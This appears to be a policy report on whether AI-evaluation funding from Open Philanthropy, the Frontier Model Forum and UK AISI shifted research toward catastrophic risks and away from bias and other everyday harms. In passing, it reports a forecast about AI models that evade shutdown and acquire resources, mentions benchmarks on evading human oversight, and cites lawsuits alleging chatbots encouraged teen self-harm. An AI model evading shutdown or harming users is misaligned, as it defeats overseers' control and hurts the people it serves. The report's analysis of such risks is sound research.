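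The grants seem to have mattered more to US AISI than to UK AISI. UK AISI had written or commissioned most of its hacking tasks, while US AISI used public benchmarks in all four areas it tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Open Philanthropy had funded two of these benchmarks, LAB-Bench and Cybench. The other two were MLAgentBench, which already existed when Open Philanthropy launched its 2023 call, and HarmBench, a test of safeguards. US AISI evidently looked for good public tests regardless of who had funded them, and the grants gave it more to choose from.

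The AI Safety Fund supported SecureBio's work on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic then adopted the virologists' average score as its threshold for notable capability. But Anthropic was already working with SecureBio on other biology tests and could probably have paid for a virology test directly. It was also one of the companies that had contributed to the fund. The outside funding therefore partly overlapped with a developer's spending on its own tests, and the fund's main contribution may have been that regulators, academics and rival developers could use the test too.

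Wider access to tests is the best argument that the grants changed something. A developer's private test can show that its new model is better than its last one, but outsiders can't use it to check the result or test a competitor's model. With Cybench, US AISI could run models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same tasks under the same conditions, and anyone could examine the tasks afterward. For about 18 months, researchers, companies and a government had a common test of hacking skill that was hard enough to be informative.

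There appears to be no public case in which a developer delayed a model or added or removed a safeguard because of a score on Cybench, LAB-Bench or the Virology Capabilities Test. There may be unpublicized cases, since companies rarely publish the discussions behind a release. But even in Anthropic's unusually detailed account of Mythos 5, the virology score only supports a classification that the company would have made by default.

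## Whether the money tilted research toward catastrophic risks

None of the funded benchmarks that developers and governments went on to use measures bias, effects on workers or harm to users' mental health. Some critics of AI safety funding argue that money for catastrophic risks pushes research on such harms aside. Counting grants can show that research on catastrophic risks grew, but showing that it crowded out other work would require evidence that research on these harms shrank, or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, because of the money.

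Changes in each topic's share of papers can be misleading. Suppose a group of universities publishes 100 papers a year on bias and 20 on catastrophic risks, and a funder then pays for 40 more on catastrophic risks. The share on bias drops from 83% to 63%, though there are still 100 papers on bias. If that number also fell to 80, the new funding might have drawn researchers away from bias, but another funder might instead have cut its budget. The new funding could also have drawn researchers away if the number stayed at 100 but would otherwise have risen to 130.

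Nobody appears to have collected direct evidence that these programs tilted research toward catastrophic risks, such as a researcher abandoning a study of bias to take a grant for a hacking benchmark, or a foundation moving its budget from one subject to the other. One possible case is Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and later led an Open Philanthropy project to build a benchmark of AI research skill. But professors run several projects at once, and the grant may have paid for extra staff without displacing other work.

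### The awards sorted by risk

Open Philanthropy, the Frontier Model Forum and UK AISI have named the recipients and subjects of at least 62 awards. The table sorts the awards by the main risk or ability each one concerns.

| Main subject | Open Philanthropy | Frontier Model Forum | UK AISI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Hacking | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Automating AI research | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
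| Control, robustness and security of AI systems | 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| General ability, such as office work, science and mathematics | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Methods, access and general testing | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Effects on people and institutions | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 28 | 14 | 20 | 62 |

Biology, hacking and AI research account for 24 of the 42 awards from Open Philanthropy and the Forum, or 57%. All 14 awards for effects on people and institutions came from UK AISI. Judging by titles and short descriptions, none of the 62 awards is mainly about bias or mental health.

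Open Philanthropy's spending looks less tilted toward catastrophic risks than its number of awards does. Its 14 awards for biology, hacking and AI research total $18.5 million, about 35% of the $53.6 million it spent on the awards in the table. It spent $30.2 million on methods, access and general testing, including RAND's $10 million award for Canary, which tests for dangerous capabilities among other work. Counting all of Canary as research on catastrophic risks would raise the 35% share to 53%.

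The categories also overlap. CVE-Bench measures attacks on ordinary web applications, which are more often criminal than catastrophic. Better statistics would improve a test of bias as much as a test of hacking. Benchmarks of office work are relevant to employment, though they measure what agents can do, not the effects on people who used to do that work. The table leaves out Anthropic's grants, the Challenge Fund, UK AISI's bounty and contracts, and two studies of how people use LLMs, on which Open Philanthropy spent $382,692.

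Of the Forum's 11 grants in 2025, four appear to concern biology (Caltech, Faculty AI, FutureHouse and SecureBio), three cybersecurity (Morgan State, Illinois and Nemesys Insights) and four the oversight, robustness or interaction of AI systems (Apollo Research, the Institute for Decentralized AI, FAR.AI and Toronto). Only the Caltech and Faculty AI titles mention biological dangers. FutureHouse's title refers to benchmarks for "responsible innovation," and SecureBio's to tasks that could enable "large-scale harm." Both organizations work mainly on biology, so their grants probably belong in the biology group, although SecureBio's test may cover other dangers too.

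Nemesys Insights' project belongs under cybersecurity if "ICS" stands for industrial control systems. FAR.AI's project on the gap between safety measures and their adversaries could concern anything from weapons to scams. Reclassifying these four projects would change the balance between biology, cybersecurity and robustness, but probably wouldn't reveal a project on bias or jobs.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the fund's calls for proposals included a subject closer to everyday harm: synthetic content, such as fake images and video. The subject appears in none of the 11 titles. Perhaps nobody proposed a good project, or the reviewers preferred other subjects. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the rejected proposals.

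The UK AI Security Institute's systemic grants are the best evidence against a general tilt toward catastrophic risks. The institute lists work on AI risk training for union workers, the effects of automation on operators' skills, and tools that help people judge whether content is reliable. The 14 projects on people and institutions received up to £200,000 each, or at most £2.8 million in total.

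The institute's later spending gives the critics more support. It had planned another £4.5 million for systemic research but does not appear to have awarded it, while its alignment fund grew to £27 million. When the UK government renamed the institute in February 2025, it also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is the closest any of the four programs came to crowding out, because the institute seems to have slowed one kind of research while expanding another. But the cause may have been a change in government policy, and the companies and philanthropists who supplied part of the £27 million might not have funded systemic research instead.

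### What applicants could propose

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks ruled out research on bias most explicitly. Open Philanthropy gave StereoSet and BiasBench, two tests of bias, as examples of projects it would not fund, even if adapted for agents. It clarified this rule in April 2024, more than five months after the call opened.

The same update excluded tests of alignment and of resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), both of which matter a great deal to people who worry about catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy was separating what agents can do from how they tend to behave, not future harms from present ones. Still, the $25 million program had no grants for research on bias.

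The companion call was broader. Open Philanthropy suggested tracking economic indicators that might reflect AI's effects, such as real interest rates, and researchers could propose surveys of how people used LLMs at work. Its grants totaled $2 million, so they could offset only a small part of the larger call's focus on capabilities.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) limited its funding for new benchmarks to catastrophic risks, but it did not apply that limit to research on evaluation methods. A statistician experienced in bias tests could therefore have applied, as long as the findings could transfer. The funder referred people with other ideas to its calls on AI governance and technical AI safety. It also cited UK AISI's bounty, *Request for Evaluations and Agent Scaffolding: Extreme Risks from Frontier AI*, whose title indicates that the program prioritized extreme risks.

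Anthropic's 2024 initiative invited work on discrimination and over-reliance on AI, as well as tests for the company's own safety thresholds. This is evidence against the claim that every program ignored present harms, but it shows only what Anthropic was willing to consider, because the company has not published whom it funded.

### Which harms get evaluated

Surveys of the whole field can show whether research on everyday harms declined. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It checked them for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

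On each subject, a report scored 0 if it omitted the subject, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave concrete results but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave results in enough detail for a reader to interpret them. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues found outside evaluations by searching for each harm, so nearly every source they found reported something on that harm, while a developer's report scored 0 for each harm it omitted. Still, the result shows that outside researchers were producing detailed tests of bias and unequal performance while the four programs were spending money.

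Developers' reporting did decline. Combining the quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues published, weighted by the number of models, gives these yearly scores:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

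Most of the drop in environmental reporting had happened by the third quarter of 2023, before Open Philanthropy opened its first call or the Forum launched the AI Safety Fund, so their money can't have caused it. Bias reporting fell most between 2023 and 2024, when the first grants were going out. But those grants went mainly to universities and nonprofits, while the scores measure what developers published about their own models. The mix of developers also changed from year to year, although Reuel and colleagues found declines within individual companies too. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent release. In the third quarter of 2025 the average bias score rose to 1.09, though it covered only 11 models.

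Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another thought companies left out environmental figures because they didn't want to look bad. Others said they lacked staff and meaningful tests. Sensitive content got more attention because it can publicly embarrass a company. None of these explanations involves competition from research on catastrophic risks.

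The survey cannot show whether the funding tilted research toward catastrophic risks, because it leaves out joint evaluation reports from groups such as UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, whose subjects were not among the seven it covered. It therefore measures only one side of the supposed trade-off.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. They found that company research had shifted toward aligning and testing models before release, and that only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias.

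Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicize problems with a product it is selling. Yet academics, who don't have products to protect, devoted only 6% of their papers to high-stakes uses and problems such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 4% for the companies. The shared gap may have more to do with data, because companies keep the records of how people use their models and outside researchers can't see them. As a result, lawsuits have sometimes revealed harms before research did. Strauss and colleagues cite cases alleging that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers.

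Ethics research was not obviously losing ground at conferences either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to find papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It counted 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. The similar counts are some evidence that safety research had not overwhelmed ethics research by 2025. But totals for six years can't show a recent change, and the safety category includes problems such as robustness that have little to do with catastrophe.

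Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. If researchers rarely cross over, a new hacking grant is unlikely to pull many people away from studying bias. But just over half of the researchers with at least two papers had work matching keywords from both fields, so some of them could switch fairly easily. Roytburg and Miller attributed the divide to separate conferences, departments and funding streams, but they measured co-authorship and did not trace funding.

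### The critics' case

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson objected to the direction of the field before most of the money arrived. In their 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, they wrote that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions that use it.

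Cuts to trust and safety teams would be direct evidence of crowding out if the same companies had moved the money to catastrophic risks, but companies also cut teams to save money. The editorial appeared in July 2023, so it is a warning about where funding was heading, not an assessment of these grants.

Roytburg and Miller describe a more general version of the complaint, the "distraction argument." According to this argument, money, talent and attention are finite, so spending them on unlikely disasters delays help for people whom AI already harms, many of them from marginalized groups. The argument works only if both causes draw on the same resources. They probably do compete for politicians' attention, because a government can pass only so many AI laws.

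Funders have their own purposes, so if Open Philanthropy had not paid for benchmarks of AI agents, the money would more likely have gone to its other causes than to tests of bias. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* lists some of Open Philanthropy's other grants, including $2.3 million for antiviral research, $450,000 for housing advocacy in Washington and $195,000 for air quality work.

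Other critics focus on who makes the decisions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how AI safety researchers form a community through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It argues that ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and from the study of existential risk are foundational to the field. Its main example of a funder is the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in 2022 with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The paper helps explain why safety researchers and their funders often share priorities, but it does not measure what other research lost.

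*Whose Safety?* (2026) also describes a community with overlapping funding networks and builds on an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that its ideas descend partly from eugenics. The origins of those ideas are a poor guide to whether a virology test is useful. The paper's criticism of companies' safety frameworks is more relevant to evaluation. Companies write these policies internally, without public deliberation, so their view of which harms count as catastrophic determines which tests matter, and even a good bias benchmark would not trigger an AI Safety Level.

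*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers share their work publicly and document it so that outsiders can challenge a small group with a lot of influence over policy. Public sharing would suit grants for software engineering or office tasks but would be dangerous for the hazardous biology tests, where outsiders most need another way to check the work.

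People also disagree about whether bias belongs under AI safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, argued that preventing human extinction and correcting who appears in AI-generated images are obviously different problems. They do need different tests. That is a reason to fund both separately, but it doesn't show which deserves more money.

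### The funders' replies

Open Philanthropy's main defense was that almost nobody was testing for extreme risks in 2023. It cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausibly" can cover quite small probabilities, but it was still a gap that the field had hardly any tests for a danger a third of its researchers took seriously.

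Some gaps remained in 2025. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared a set of benchmarks with 13 capabilities in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and found no questions in them about evading human oversight, replicating autonomously or doing AI research. The result depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose, since METR's RE-Bench already tested AI research skills.

Some everyday harms were neglected too, so neglect alone doesn't settle the question. Only 15 of the 186 developer reports that Reuel and colleagues examined mentioned the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators, and there were almost no outside studies of those conditions. Grants to testers would have helped less in this area, because developers hold most of the evidence.

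Whether catastrophic risks deserve priority depends heavily on how likely they are. Open Philanthropy reported that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most worried third of participants gave a median probability of 7.5% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. In a population of eight billion, these figures imply 600 million and 800,000 expected deaths. If the $25 million benchmark program reduced the risk by one part in a thousand, it would save 600,000 lives at about $42 each by the first estimate, or 800 lives at about $31,000 each by the second.

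The one-in-a-thousand reduction is invented, and there is reason to doubt it because there are no public cases of a funded test changing a release. Many critics would also reject the calculation because it ignores who bears the harm and counts a speculative future death the same as one today. Still, the calculation shows why two informed people can disagree completely about the same grant.

The tests might narrow that disagreement. In a follow-up to the tournament, the worried group gave a 28.3% chance that evaluators would find, by 2030, models able to spread, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The skeptics gave a 1% chance and said such a finding would make them more worried. If the tests kept finding nothing, the critics would have a stronger case for spending elsewhere. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that strict regulation would be a huge overreach if experts had exaggerated the danger.

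A funder could also reply that others were paying for research on present harms. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which contributed to the AI Safety Fund, also helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, as did the Omidyar Network and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. McGovern evidently kept supporting research on deployed AI after it joined the fund. Founders Pledge even used its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund to support the EvalEval Coalition. Coalition members had carried out the survey by Reuel and colleagues, though the grant came after the survey and paid for other work.

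The funders' aims were public. Open Philanthropy listed what it would not fund, labeled the grants as work on potential risks from advanced AI and explained its reasoning at length. This openness answers any suspicion of a hidden agenda, but openly stated funding priorities can still change what a field studies, and Open Philanthropy hoped its grants would do so.

### Philanthropists, companies and conflicts of interest

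Philanthropic and company money could tilt research for different reasons. Open Philanthropy had no model to sell, and its 2025 list of priority capabilities drew on the views of its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, so the tilt came from a belief about which risks matter most. Companies had commercial reasons to avoid some subjects. A test that finds bias makes a product already on sale look bad, while a strong score on a virology test can make a model look capable, though it may also require expensive safeguards. The companies behind the AI Safety Fund chose to fund research on dangers they were already writing into their safety frameworks.

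Anthropic offered grantees under Open Philanthropy's 2023 call free API access to its latest deployed model, and OpenAI was willing to consider higher usage limits or nonstandard access. These offers saved researchers money and did not give the companies control over what was studied, but they meant that some grantees would depend on a developer's goodwill while testing its products.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its best-known conflict of interest, Ajeya Cotra's marriage to Paul Christiano, in a footnote to the 2023 call. It added there that Christiano no longer worked for METR or for the organization where METR began. In the call, Open Philanthropy also thanked Christiano and Beth Barnes, who led METR, for feedback on a draft. The footnote did not show how much their advice shaped the call.

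In a less noticed overlap, three professors who also gave feedback on that draft, Percy Liang, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Florian Tramèr, later led projects that received $3.9 million under the call, about a fifth of the money that public grant records account for. All three were obvious choices to consult and to fund. The call was open to everyone for more than eight months, which limited any advantage from seeing it early. But applicants who help write the criteria may steer them toward work they already want to do, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how it handled this risk.

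The funders also borrowed priorities from one another. Open Philanthropy took four of the research questions in its 2025 call from a list by UK AISI, and it thanked Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, for feedback. Sharing priorities saved effort and avoided contradictory demands on researchers, but it also made each funder less likely to notice a subject the other had missed.

Before the 2023 launch, Cotra surveyed experts on existential risk, including Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. They were sensible people to ask whether benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, but a group chosen for its expertise on existential risk could not have settled whether the money would do more good if spent on reducing other harms.
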